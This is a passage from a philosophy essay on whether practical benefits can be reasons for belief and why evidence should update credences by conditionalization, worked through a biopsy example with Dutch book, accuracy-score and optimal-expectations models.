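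Müller and Díaz read Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen as appealing to the goals a person *ought* to have. For example, someone may have good practical reason to find out whether a lawn treatment harms the environment, even if he doesn't care. Evidence that it is harmful then gives him a reason to believe that it is. In *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen (2018) also argues that evidence generally permits a belief rather than requiring it. Someone who reads that Russell was left-handed may believe it, but he does nothing wrong if he forms no belief.

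That seems right about a reader who gives the matter no thought, but not about one who reads the evidence and concludes that Russell was *right*-handed. The second reader has made a mistake even if nobody has any reason to care about the answer, and it is hard to see which goal would explain why. Appealing to goals that people ought to have also requires an account of that "ought". Müller and Díaz note that Steglich-Petersen accepts that his version therefore no longer fits easily with naturalism.

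Müller and Díaz also tested whether people without philosophical training share Kelly's judgement. In one of their stories, a reliable friend tells Nancy that the state beverage of Delaware is milk, which she has no desire to know. Participants rated statements about such cases from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those who accepted that the character was indifferent and had reliable information tended to agree that the character ought to believe it, with average ratings of about 5.5 in the first study and 5.6 in the second. But 109 of 189 participants in the first study and 174 of 301 in the second rejected at least one of the conditions Kelly builds into his cases. Most often, they thought that the character would prefer a true belief to a false one.

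Participants who thought that the character should prefer to follow the available information were also more likely to think that she ought to believe it. Müller and Díaz take this to support the explanation that appeals to goals people ought to have. But an intrinsicalist could agree that she should have this preference, because people ought to follow their evidence. Müller and Díaz reply that participants agreed less with a statement of intrinsicalism than with the statement about her preference. That was true in the first study, where the averages were 4.39 for intrinsicalism and 4.99 for the preference, but in the second study, which used improved wording, they were 4.82 and 4.70. The studies therefore support Kelly's judgement about the cases better than they support any explanation of it.

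### A useful policy in a useless case

An instrumentalist can also say that following the evidence is a good general policy, even if it sometimes achieves nothing. A simple model helps to assess this reply. Suppose that 100 patients receive a result pointing to malignancy. For 90 of them, believing what the result supports leads to better choices, with a benefit of 5 units each after allowing for distress. The other 10 will have the same treatment and make the same plans whatever they believe, so the belief's only effect is to leave each of them 3 units worse off.

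If all 100 follow the evidence, the total gain is 450 − 30 = 420 units. If the 10 with losses make an exception, the total gain is 450. Always following the evidence is a good policy, but allowing exceptions is better.

The instrumentalist may answer that frightened people are bad at recognising exceptions. If 7 of the 90 wrongly excuse themselves, they lose 35 units, which is more than the 30 units that the real exceptions save. The strict policy is then better, and patients may do best if they follow the evidence without asking whether doing so benefits them. But this is a reason to adopt the policy, and a patient who correctly recognises that she is one of the 10 can accept it and still ask what reason she has to apply the policy in her own case. Rule-consequentialists, who judge actions by the rules that would do the most good, face the same question in ethics.

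Instrumentalists could say that she only seems to have such a reason. They could argue that people benefit so much from treating evidence as a reason that they keep doing so even where it isn't one, and that Kelly's judgement about Russell could be a product of this habit. The reply is consistent, but the benefits of the habit could equally explain why people have become good at noticing reasons that exist regardless of those benefits. The reply also implies that once the truth had stopped being useful to the patient, she would have no real reason to believe that her lump is malignant, however many further tests indicated that it was.

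### Judging beliefs by the truths they promote

Kelly's objection depends on what believers want, which a theory of evidence need not mention. A utilitarian judges actions by the pleasure and pain they produce, whether or not the person acting cares about either. Similarly, an epistemic consequentialist judges beliefs by how well they promote true belief and prevent false belief, whatever the believer's goals. Berker prefers the name "epistemic teleology" and thinks most contemporary epistemologists accept some form of it. The best-known example is process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough proportion of true beliefs.

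Trivial truths are still a problem for this approach. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* describes a dilemma from Stephen Grimm, who imagines someone carelessly counting the specks of dust on a desk and concluding that there are eighteen. If only truths about interesting matters have value, the theory gives no basis for criticising this belief. But if all truths have value, a true belief about the dust would be worth having for its own sake, which Grimm finds deeply implausible.

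Berker's own objection concerns trade-offs. He takes his main example from Roderick Firth, in a version by Richard Fumerton. A scientist has concluded, after careful thought, that God does not exist. His only chance of a grant is from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and he is too bad a liar to pretend. With the money, he would make discoveries that gave him many new true beliefs and corrected many false ones. Suppose each true belief counts as +1 and each false one as −1, and the grant would bring him 1,000 true beliefs. Even if God does not exist, believing in God to get the grant scores 999. Yet hardly anyone would say this belief was epistemically justified.

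Berker concludes that a belief's justification never depends on whether it promotes true beliefs about *other* propositions. He calls this the separateness of propositions. The name echoes the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they let a gain for one person make up for a loss to another. In ethics, some trade-offs between people seem acceptable, such as letting one person die to save five. Berker thinks no such trade-off between propositions can justify a belief.

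Firth's case also shows that comfort is the wrong kind of reason for belief because it doesn't bear on whether the patient's lump is benign, not because it is practical. Suppose that believing the lump is benign would let her concentrate on an anatomy course and learn 1,000 truths. This benefit consists entirely of true beliefs, but it is no more evidence about her lump than a good night's sleep would be.

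### Restricting which consequences count

Foley's version avoids the grant case because its goal concerns only what the scientist believes *now*, and his discoveries would come later. A consequentialist could also exclude true beliefs that a belief merely causes. Berker objects that both restrictions seem designed to escape the counterexample, since if true beliefs are valuable, future ones should count too. He adds that deliberation takes time, so on Foley's view someone who hopes to reach the right answer in ten minutes would have the wrong goal. This second point is less convincing, because Foley's goal could be a standard for assessing beliefs at a given moment even if no one aims at it when inquiring.

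Berker's main reply is that trade-offs can also occur at a single moment. Suppose someone finds three claims equally plausible but knows that exactly one of them is false. Believing all three would give him two true beliefs and one false one, which looks like a net gain, but Berker thinks the person should suspend judgement on all three. If a false belief counts more than twice as much as a true one, believing all three is a net loss, but it becomes a net gain again if enough equally plausible claims are added and still only one is false.

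This case may not involve a trade-off between propositions. Each claim has a probability of 2/3. If a false belief is *w* times as bad as a true one is good, the expected value of believing any one claim is 2/3 − *w*/3, which is positive when *w* is less than 2. Believing all three is worthwhile under the same condition. A consequentialist who assessed each belief separately would therefore reach the verdict that Berker rejects. The case is a problem for anyone who thinks that high probability is enough for belief, including many evidentialists.

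Another of Berker's cases is harder to answer. A man comes to believe that a woman loves him by pulling petals off a daisy. He is extraordinarily good at introspection, so at the same moment he forms many true beliefs about that belief, such as that he has it and that he formed it on a sunny Saturday by pulling petals. These beliefs are true partly because he has the original one, which therefore contributes to many truths, and not merely by causing them. The original belief is still unjustified and, unlike the three claims, has nothing in its favour when assessed alone.

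Process reliabilists avoid this result because they look only at the process that directly produced the belief, and picking petals is unreliable. Berker then imagines someone who, whenever he considers a number, believes it is not prime. He would be right about 92 per cent of the first million numbers, and that proportion approaches 100 per cent as the range grows. But he is not justified in believing that 7 is not prime. A reliabilist could define the process more narrowly, for example as judging single-digit numbers, but Berker thinks similar cases will arise however the reliabilist defines it.

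The most effective restriction would be to count only the chance that the belief itself is true. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes a consequentialist who holds that people should believe what fits their evidence because this gives them the best chance of reaching the truth. This gives the right result about the scientist, the daisy and the number 7 when it is applied to one proposition at a time. But it makes the theory hard to distinguish from the rule that people should believe what their evidence supports. Berker says that under a similar restriction, the consequentialist part of the theory no longer explains anything. If truth is valuable and beliefs are justified by promoting it, a consequentialist still has to explain why gaining 1,000 truths about other subjects does not help justify a belief.

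### One source or two

If instrumentalists who appeal to all of a person's goals were right, evidence and comfort would both be reasons for belief because they serve those goals. They would also be easier to weigh against each other, since the biopsy result would matter only as much as being right about the lump mattered to the patient. A strict policy of following the evidence would also rest on her goals, but it would exclude her relief from the decision about what to believe.

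Foley's version would unify much less. Evidence and comfort would both be reasons because each served a goal, but evidence would serve truth and comfort would serve well-being. Someone could know that both are goals without knowing how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

If instrumentalism fails, practical reasons for belief may still exist. Kelly's cases suggest that evidence can be a reason for belief even when the truth is useless, and Berker's cases suggest that evidence does not provide reasons by producing as many true beliefs as possible. Both conclusions are open to moderate pragmatists, who say that there are two fundamentally different kinds of reason for belief, and to evidentialists, who say that there is only one. Neither conclusion settles whether the patient's distress counts against believing that her lump is malignant, but together they make it unlikely that her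 biopsy result counts only because the truth would be useful to her.

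## Why evidence should change belief by conditionalization

On almost every view discussed so far, the biopsy result counts against the patient's lump being benign. The standard answer to how far it should move her is a rule called conditionalization. Someone who learns some evidence, and nothing more, should adopt as her new credence in a claim her old credence in it *conditional on* that evidence. Bayes' rule gives the conditional credence:

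P(benign | result) = P(result | benign) × P(benign) / P(result)

The patient's result points to malignancy. The probability of this result is 0.2 × 0.5 for a benign lump plus 0.8 × 0.5 for a malignant one, or 0.5 in total. Her conditional credence that the lump is benign, given the result, is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.2, and this is her posterior. A clear result, which has probability 0.8 if the lump is benign and 0.2 if it is malignant, would have raised that credence to 0.8.

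Bayes' rule is a theorem about the credences a person has at one time. On Monday, the patient could have a credence of 0.2 conditional on a particular result, then read that result on Tuesday and settle on 0.3 without violating Bayes' rule. Conditionalization rules this out, so it needs a separate argument.

### Selling at 0.2 and buying back at 0.3

The best-known argument is about betting. According to *Dutch book arguments and consistency*, Paul Teller published the first demonstration in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose her money whatever happens. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.2 in a claim considers 0.2 a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true.

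Suppose the patient plans to move only to 0.3 if the result points to malignancy, perhaps because a lower figure would frighten her, and to 0.8 if it is clear. A bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her three bets:

1. On Monday she sells, for 0.2, a bet that pays 1 if the lump is benign. If the result is clear, the bet is off and she returns the money. The price is fair by her conditional credence.
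2. Also on Monday, she stakes 0.05 at even odds on the result pointing to malignancy. This is fair because her credence that it will is 0.5.
3. If the result does point to malignancy, on Tuesday she pays 0.3, by then her fair price, for a bet that pays 1 if the lump is benign.

| Result | Bets on the lump | Side bet on the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to malignancy | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
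| Clear | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Whether the lump is benign makes no difference, because she has taken both sides of that bet. If she planned to move to 0.1, the bookmaker would reverse the two bets on the lump and leave the side bet as it was. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar set of three wagers and calls it a *diachronic* Dutch book, because the last wager must come after the others.

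The size of the loss comes from the gap between the patient's present credence and the average of her planned credences. The two results are equally likely, so her planned credences of 0.3 and 0.8 average 0.55, which is 0.05 more than her present credence of 0.5. If she planned to conditionalize, they would average 0.5. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, proves that people whose present credences are a weighted average of their possible future ones are safe from a sure loss of this kind.

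#### What a loss of money could show

The patient can refuse to bet, and few patients are ever offered such bets. If the sure loss were the argument's whole point, it would give her a reason to keep her plans secret, and it would seem to be the wrong kind of reason for a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Frank Ramsey mentioned the threat of a sure loss only in passing, and that philosophers have long debated what he meant it to show.

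On a better reading, the loss only reveals an inconsistency. If the result points to malignancy, the bet the patient sells on Monday and the one she buys on Tuesday pay the same amount in the same circumstances. Yet on Monday she values that bet at 0.2 on the supposition that the result points to malignancy, while planning to value it at 0.3 if it does. These values conflict even if nobody ever offers her a bet.

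This reading supports a rule about plans, but it is less clear that it supports a rule about what she does on Tuesday. A bookmaker could also buy the bet from a wife whose credence is 0.2 and sell it to a husband whose credence is 0.3. The couple would be certain to lose 0.1 between them, but neither is irrational for disagreeing with the other. Someone might say that the patient on Tuesday is likewise free to disagree with the patient on Monday. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* accepts that a person who reaches a new credence without following a rule fixed in advance is not open to a Dutch book. But on Monday the patient has both the conditional credence and the plan, so she can't explain the conflict between them as a change of mind.

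The patient must also endorse the plan. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present credences to match those she expects to have later. A similar betting argument supports this principle, but the principle has compelling counterexamples. Suppose the patient is certain that a sedative will leave her tomorrow with a credence of 0.9 that her lump is benign. If she sells a bet on this at 0.5 today and buys it back at 0.9 tomorrow, she is certain to lose 0.4. She still has no reason to be more confident today, because the sedative isn't evidence about her lump. She predicts the change but doesn't endorse it as a response to anything she will learn. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the betting arguments we should accept from those we can ignore, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that the test is too demanding for people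 who have grounds to doubt themselves.

### Which plan should she expect to be most accurate?

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) ask which updating rule a person can expect to have the best epistemic results. They prove, without appealing to betting, that under certain conditions this rule is always conditionalization.

The proof needs a measure of accuracy. The best-known one is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a credence and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. The patient, with a credence of 0.2 that her lump is benign, scores 0.04 if it is malignant and 0.64 if it is benign. A person's total score is the sum of the scores for each of their credences.

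The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that anyone who has a particular credence expects that credence to score better than any other. If her credence is *p*, the score she expects from a credence of *x* is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *x* equals *p*. Some natural measures are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, someone at 0.2 would expect to do best at 0, and so would always have a motive to exaggerate. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, describe proper measures as those on which probabilistic credences are "smug".

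With a proper measure, the proof runs as follows:

1. The patient knows that she will learn exactly one of several possible results. A plan assigns a credence to each.
2. The expected score of a plan is the average of its expected scores after each result, weighted by how probable the results are.
3. Among the cases in which a particular result arrives, the share of her credence that goes to a benign lump is her credence conditional on that result. By propriety, she expects to do best in those cases by adopting exactly that conditional credence.
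4. What she plans for one result has no effect on her score after another, so the best plan overall has the best credence for each result. That plan is conditionalization.

Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short version of this proof for any number of results. In the patient's case, several plans compare like this:

| Plan | Credence if the result points to malignancy | Credence if it is clear | Expected Brier score |
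|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Move only to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.165 |
| Treat the test as conclusive | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Believe the comforting thing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.34 |

Conditionalizing may still turn out badly. If her lump is benign and the result misleads her, she will score 0.64, whereas staying at 0.5 would have scored 0.25. The argument is only that she shouldn't expect conditionalizing to do worse. It also counts only the accuracy of the credences in the plan, not any further truths a belief might lead to, such as the scientist's discoveries in Berker's grant case.

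#### Whose expectations?

The expected scores in the table all depend on the credences the patient had before the result. Pettigrew and Briggs ask why she should be guided by those credences, since they are out of date once the result has arrived. The proof therefore shows which *plan* she should have on Monday. A conclusion about Tuesday requires a further principle, such as that people should carry out their plans unless something happens that they hadn't allowed for.

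*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) returns to an argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that applies after the evidence is in. The patient keeps her old credences as weights but ignores every case that the result has ruled out. Two cases remain: a benign lump with this result, weighted 0.1, and a malignant lump with this result, weighted 0.4. If *x* is her new credence that the lump is benign, she should minimise 0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.4*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* derives the general result from propriety. The argument needs no principle about plans, but a sceptic who thinks the old credences have lost their authority will ask why the patient should still use them to weigh the remaining cases.

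None of this shows that her initial credence was reasonable. If she had started with a credence of 0.99 that her lump was benign, for no good reason, she would expect to do best by moving to about 0.96, and she would still believe it was benign. Conditionalization only governs how credences change, so a person who follows it perfectly may still believe something absurd.

### Doing better whatever happens

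The expected-accuracy argument also assumes that people should choose whatever has the best expected value. Some decision theorists reject this because it leaves too little room for caution about risk. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore look for an argument based on dominance, the much less controversial principle that people shouldn't choose an option if another would do better whatever happens.

They score a person's initial credences and her updating plan together, by adding the inaccuracy of her credences before the evidence to their inaccuracy after it. They prove that if she plans to do anything other than conditionalize her initial credences on the evidence, some other pair of credences and plan is certain to score better.

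Before the result, the patient who plans to move to 0.3 has credences of 0.1 that the lump is benign and the result will point to malignancy, 0.4 that it is malignant and the result will point to malignancy, 0.4 that it is benign and the result will be clear, and 0.1 that it is malignant and the result will be clear. She could instead start with 0.129, 0.381, 0.393 and 0.097, and then conditionalize. Her credence that the lump is benign would then be about 0.25 after a result pointing to malignancy, or 0.80 after a clear one. The table adds the Brier scores for the four initial credences to the score for her later credence that the lump is benign.

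| What happens | Her credences and plan | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, result points to malignancy | 0.630 | 0.628 |
| Benign, result points to malignancy | 1.630 | 1.626 |
| Benign, clear result | 0.580 | 0.579 |
| Malignant, clear result | 1.780 | 1.775 |

The improvements are tiny, but there is one in every row, so we can criticise her plan without relying on her own view of how likely each row is.

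The alternative changes both her plan and her initial credences, starting with a credence of 0.522 that the lump is benign. So the argument shows that her credences and her plan don't fit together, but not that she should keep the credences and correct the plan. Pettigrew and Briggs say it establishes only the "wide scope" requirement that the two fit together. They compare someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes his mind, and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. He would have done better not to buy them, but it isn't irrational to change one's mind. Similarly, a patient who decides on Tuesday that her starting credence of 0.5 was silly may have good reason not to update it by conditioning.

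Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, gives a counterexample to one of the theorem's claims as originally stated, concludes that the argument is unsound, and looks for a way to repair it. Readers can check the patient's example by hand from the table, but a rule for everyone depends on the general theorem.

### When it is unclear what the evidence is

Greaves and Wallace assume that the patient will learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive results, and that she will learn it if and only if it is true. *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (Schoenfield 2017) shows that their result depends on these assumptions. In general, when one learns something, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition *that one has learned it*.

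Conditionalizing on a test result and conditionalizing on having learned it can give different probabilities if the way the news reaches the patient depends on her condition. Suppose a clinic telephones the same day when a result points to malignancy and the sample looks urgent. Every malignant sample with this result looks urgent, but only half of the benign ones do. When the clinic calls, conditionalizing on the result alone raises the patient's probability of malignancy to 0.2. But the probability of such a call is 0.8 if the lump is malignant and 0.1 if it is benign, so conditionalizing on having learned the result this way raises it to about 0.33.

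One could reply that what she actually learned is that the clinic rang, and that ordinary conditionalization gives the right answer if she uses all her evidence. Schoenfield considers this response with the example of someone who learns from the radio that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without her learning it. If her evidence is instead that the radio is reporting rain, she might hear only static and miss the report. If it is that she has an experience of hearing a report, she might still fail to notice the reporter's accent or a pause between words. The response works only if rational people are certain in advance that they will notice every feature of their experience that they could learn about, and that they will never learn anything else directly.

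Schoenfield's own rule is demanding too. Someone who conditionalizes on having learned something becomes certain that she has learned it, and a tired or distracted patient may not be justified in being certain. Schoenfield accepts that rationality requires this certainty if rational updating is whatever maximises expected accuracy, but leaves open whether it is.

People can also become certain of things that are false, for instance if the laboratory has mixed up two samples. Pettigrew (2020) credits Michael Rescorla with noticing that the usual arguments for conditionalization exclude this possibility. Pettigrew shows that versions of the betting and dominance arguments still work when false certainties are allowed, provided that the things a person might become certain of are mutually exclusive.

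### Deciding whether to look

Conditionalization applies to evidence a person already has. Whether the patient should have the biopsy is a separate question. A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 is relevant to it, because it shows that a coherent person always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

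Suppose an operation would lower the patient's welfare by 2 units whether her lump is malignant or benign, and leaving the lump alone would lower it by 6 if it is malignant and by nothing if it is benign. Without a test, the expected loss from leaving it is 3, so she should have the operation and lose 2. If she has the test and the result points to malignancy, she should still have the operation. If the result is clear, the expected loss from leaving the lump falls to 1.2, and she can skip the operation. Her expected loss before taking the test is the average of 2 and 1.2, which is 1.6, so having the test is worth 0.4 units.

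Like the accuracy proof, the general proof treats each possible result separately. Given any result, the best option is at least as good as the one she would have chosen without looking. So having the evidence first can't make her expected outcome worse, and improves it if some result would give her a good reason to choose differently.

The theorem assumes that she will conditionalize and that the evidence is free. If reading the result would cause her more than 0.4 units of distress, the evidence isn't free, and she may reasonably decline the test. Evidentialists can agree, since declining a test is an action. *Can free evidence be bad?* identifies another limit, which concerns people with imprecise credences, such as anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Such credences may be rational for some people, and on plausible theories of how those people should decide, free evidence is not always worth having.

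#### Norms of inquiry

Gathering evidence also takes attention. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman (2020) imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To count correctly, she has to ignore the people and traffic around her and any inferences she could draw from what she already knows. From this she draws a norm of inquiry, or "zetetic" norm, that someone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it. But epistemologists commonly hold that people are always permitted to believe what they have excellent evidence for. During that hour, this second norm permits her to form a belief about the passing traffic, while the zetetic norm implies that she ought not to.

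Friedman argues that if both norms are epistemic, epistemology gives inquirers incoherent advice. She doesn't claim that the counter has to violate the permission, since nobody has to do everything they are permitted to do. The conflict is sharper with conditionalization because it is a requirement. If the counter notices a bus, she is supposed to adjust every credence the bus bears on, and a person with limited attention could lose count while doing it.

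A common reply, which Falbo (2023) gives in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, is that norms of inquiry are practical. *On instrumental zetetic normativity* allows that people can have epistemic reasons to inquire but holds that any *duty* to do so is practical. On this view, Friedman has found an ordinary conflict between the practical and the epistemic. This seems right about the patient. If she spends the afternoon comparing surgeons instead of working out what her result implies about her sister's risk, she has chosen how to use her time. But if she does consider her sister's risk, her wish to get back to the surgeons has no bearing on what her credence should be. The reply is harder to accept for anyone who thinks real people always have a duty to conditionalize, because they can consider only a few questions at once.

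### One rule and two kinds of value

Pettigrew (2020) counts two practical arguments for conditionalization and two epistemic ones. The betting argument and the dominance argument both show that a rival plan does worse whatever happens, the first in money and the second in accuracy. Greaves and Wallace's argument also has a practical counterpart, which Peter Brown published in 1976. Brown judges an updating plan by the choices it would lead to. With the costs above, the patient would have the operation at a credence of 0.3 just as she would at 0.2, so moving only to 0.3 would do her no harm. But if the operation cost 3 units and leaving a malignant lump cost 4, she should operate only if her credence in a benign lump was below 0.25. At 0.3 she would leave the lump alone, although by her conditional credence of 0.2 that has an expected cost of 3.2, compared with 3 for the operation. Brown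 proved that conditionalizing never has a worse expected outcome than another plan, and that for every other plan there is some decision in which conditionalizing does better.

The practical and epistemic arguments are mathematically very close. Suppose the patient can buy bets that pay 1 if her lump is benign, at prices spread evenly from 0 to 1, and she buys all those priced below her credence *x*. Her total profit is *vx* − *x*²/2, where *v* is 1 if the lump is benign and 0 if it isn't. Her Brier score, (*v* − *x*)², equals *v* minus twice that profit. The credence that minimises her expected Brier score therefore also maximises her expected profit from these bets, so we should expect the two arguments to support the same rule.

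The arguments for conditionalization support it for different reasons, and the difference matters when no choice depends on the belief. Suppose the patient's treatment and all her other plans are already fixed. Brown's argument then gives her no reason to prefer a credence of 0.2 to one of 0.5, since both lead to the same choices. The accuracy argument still favours planning to conditionalize, with an expected score of 0.16 rather than 0.25, and other plans still fail the betting argument, read as a test of consistency. An evidentialist will welcome this result, but an instrumentalist can accept every step of the accuracy proof and still ask what an accurate credence is worth to someone who has no use for it, because the proof assumes that accuracy is valuable.

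## What happens to updating when a belief's benefits are counted

The accuracy proof gives comfort no value. Suppose the patient values it and wants the credence that is best for her overall. In a model invented for illustration, a credence of *c* that her lump is benign brings comfort worth *b* times *c*, and each unit of expected Brier score costs her *k*. If her evidence supports a credence of *p*, the value of having credence *c* is

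*bc* − *k*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²]

Each small increase in *c* adds comfort at the rate *b* and adds inaccuracy at the rate 2*k*(*c* − *p*). The two rates are equal when

*c* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*)

so this is the best credence, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. After her biopsy result *p* is 0.2. If *b* is 0.2 and *k* is 1, her best credence is 0.3.

| Credence that the lump is benign | Comfort | Expected Brier score | Comfort minus score |
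|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.52 | −0.36 |

This is a simple version of Bradley's proposal that practical reasons shift a credence set by the evidence. The size of the shift depends on how much accuracy matters. If *k* were 0.1, because little depended on being right about the lump, her best credence would be 1. It also depends on comfort rising steadily with credence. If she could sleep only with a credence of at least 0.5, and sleep was worth 0.1, she should raise her credence to exactly 0.5, since the loss from the extra inaccuracy would be 0.09.

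In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) derive a formula of the same form for someone waiting for a possible electric shock. Dread of the shock replaces *b*, and the prize for accuracy and the mental effort of self-deception together replace *k*.

The comfort term makes the scoring rule improper, since a patient whose credence that the lump is benign is 0.2 now expects a better score from a credence of 0.3. Any bonus that grows with the credence has this effect, including approval that a training process rewards. A bonus that depended only on whether the lump was benign would not have this effect, since the patient would get it whatever she believed.

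An improper rule is also unstable. If the patient moved to 0.3 and then used 0.3 as her new *p*, her best credence would be 0.4, then 0.5, and so on up to 1. The formula gives a definite answer only if *p* stays fixed at the value the evidence supports.

### A second unfavourable test

Suppose a second, independent test of the same accuracy also points to malignancy. On the evidence alone, her credence that the lump is benign falls from 0.2 to about 0.059. There are several ways she can now treat the comfort of believing it is benign.

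| What she does after the second result | Credence that the lump is benign |
|---|---|
| Conditionalizes from 0.2 and ignores comfort | 0.059 |
| Conditionalizes from 0.2, then adds the comfort term | 0.159 |
| Conditionalizes from 0.3 and adds nothing | 0.097 |
| Conditionalizes from 0.3, then adds the comfort term | 0.197 |

The right answer by the standard she has adopted is 0.159. She gets 0.197 by counting her comfort twice, because the 0.3 she started from already included it. The mistake is easier to see if the second letter from the clinic only asks her to confirm her address. Conditionalizing on that leaves her at 0.3, but she then adds the comfort term, as she would after any letter, and ends up at 0.4.

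Conditionalizing from an adjusted credence can also stop her from learning. If her evidence had supported 0.95, comfort would have raised her credence to 1. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so no later result could change her mind.

To avoid these errors, the patient has to keep a separate credence based only on the evidence. She could remember the size of the adjustment and subtract it before each update, but that amounts to keeping the same record. Subtraction also fails once her credence has reached 1, because she would have raised both 0.92 and 0.99 to 1 and could not recover which one she started from.

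An evidentialist might take this as a victory, because the separate credence changes with each result, as a belief should, and the patient has to consult it before she can work out anything else. A pragmatist can reply that evidence is part of every calculation of what to believe, but that comfort is part of it too. Similarly, a pharmacist has to know a patient's weight to calculate a dose, but that doesn't make the weight the only reason to give the drug.

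The example does show that she can't let comfort influence all of her credences. It must not affect *p* in the formula or her estimates of *b* and *k*. If she exaggerated how much comfort the belief would bring because the thought was pleasant, she would get the calculation wrong by her own standard. A robust pragmatist can accept this and add that an honest record is worth keeping because it is useful. Her doctor could even keep it instead of her. So the need for a record shows only that the calculation requires evidence, which is much less than evidentialists claim.

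The pragmatist faces an awkward question about which number is the patient's belief. If the patient uses 0.2 to decide on surgery and 0.3 only to soothe herself, 0.2 seems to be her real credence and 0.3 closer to a pleasant thought. If she acts on 0.3, it is a real credence, but it makes her decisions worse.

### Putting the comfort into the starting point

The economists Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) build on the second possibility in *Optimal Expectations*. People in their model enjoy the prospect of good things to come, so optimism makes them happier now. But they also act on their optimism, which makes their decisions worse. In their slides for the paper, Brunnermeier and Parker call this assumption "no split personality", meaning that someone can't enjoy believing she will be rich tomorrow while saving as if she won't be.

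"Optimal expectations" are the beliefs that maximise a person's average wellbeing over her life, counting both effects. They are nearly always somewhat optimistic, because a small bias brings a first-order gain and only a second-order loss. Raising the patient's credence from 0.2 to 0.21 likewise adds 0.002 of comfort and loses 0.0001 in accuracy, but the loss grows with the square of the distance while the comfort grows only in proportion to it.

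Brunnermeier and Parker avoid double counting by choosing a whole system of probabilities at once. The probabilities must obey the usual laws, and people can't believe in something impossible. Someone without a lottery ticket can't believe that she will win, though a ticket holder can be sure of it. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the result as a theory of prior beliefs for people who then update as Bayesians.

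Comfort might raise the patient's starting credence from 0.5 to 0.6, after which she would conditionalize as usual. She would be at about 0.27 after one unfavourable result and 0.086 after two, compared with 0.2 and 0.059 on the evidence alone, and the difference would keep shrinking with further unfavourable results. If comfort instead added 0.1 to each new evidential credence, the difference would persist, and she would still be at about 0.1 after ten unfavourable results.

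A patient who starts with the rosy prior also conditionalizes perfectly, so the bookmaker who profited from a planned move to 0.3 could not profit from her. The arguments for conditionalization leave open which prior to start with, so evidentialists cannot rely on them alone to rule out believing something for comfort. They need a further argument that a prior should not be chosen for the pleasure it gives.

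The theory still relies on a record of the evidence, but the believer has no access to it. The model averages wellbeing over the true probabilities and distorts only people's own beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that a hard-wired, unconscious process turns the true probabilities into comfortable ones, and that people don't know about this process and can't work backwards to the truth. So nobody in the model treats comfort as a reason for belief. The theory describes how beliefs might come to serve wellbeing, and an evidentialist could accept all of it as an account of human error.

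A person's attachment to her old view could also affect how much she updates. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Belief Updating*, new information prompts someone to give up her prior. Acting on a new belief could turn out worse in some circumstances than acting on the old one, and she gives these possible losses more weight than the possible gains. She therefore changes her mind less than Bayes' rule requires, and in some cases she responds less to bad news than to good news.

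### Beliefs that change the facts

The patient's confidence has no effect on her lump, but John Doe's confidence raises his chance of recovery from 10 to 30 per cent. Suppose that his chance rises in a straight line with his credence *c*, so that it is 0.1 + 0.2*c*. The only credence that matches the chance it produces is then 0.125. If John became certain that he would recover, his chance would rise to only 0.3, so he would be far too confident even though the belief had helped him.

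A credence of 0 has a better expected Brier score (0.1) than a credence of 0.125 (about 0.109). If he despairs, he will probably die, which would make his despair accurate. Someone who chose credences for their expected accuracy, and counted their effects on the facts, would therefore despair, even though the evidence would then support a credence of 0.1.

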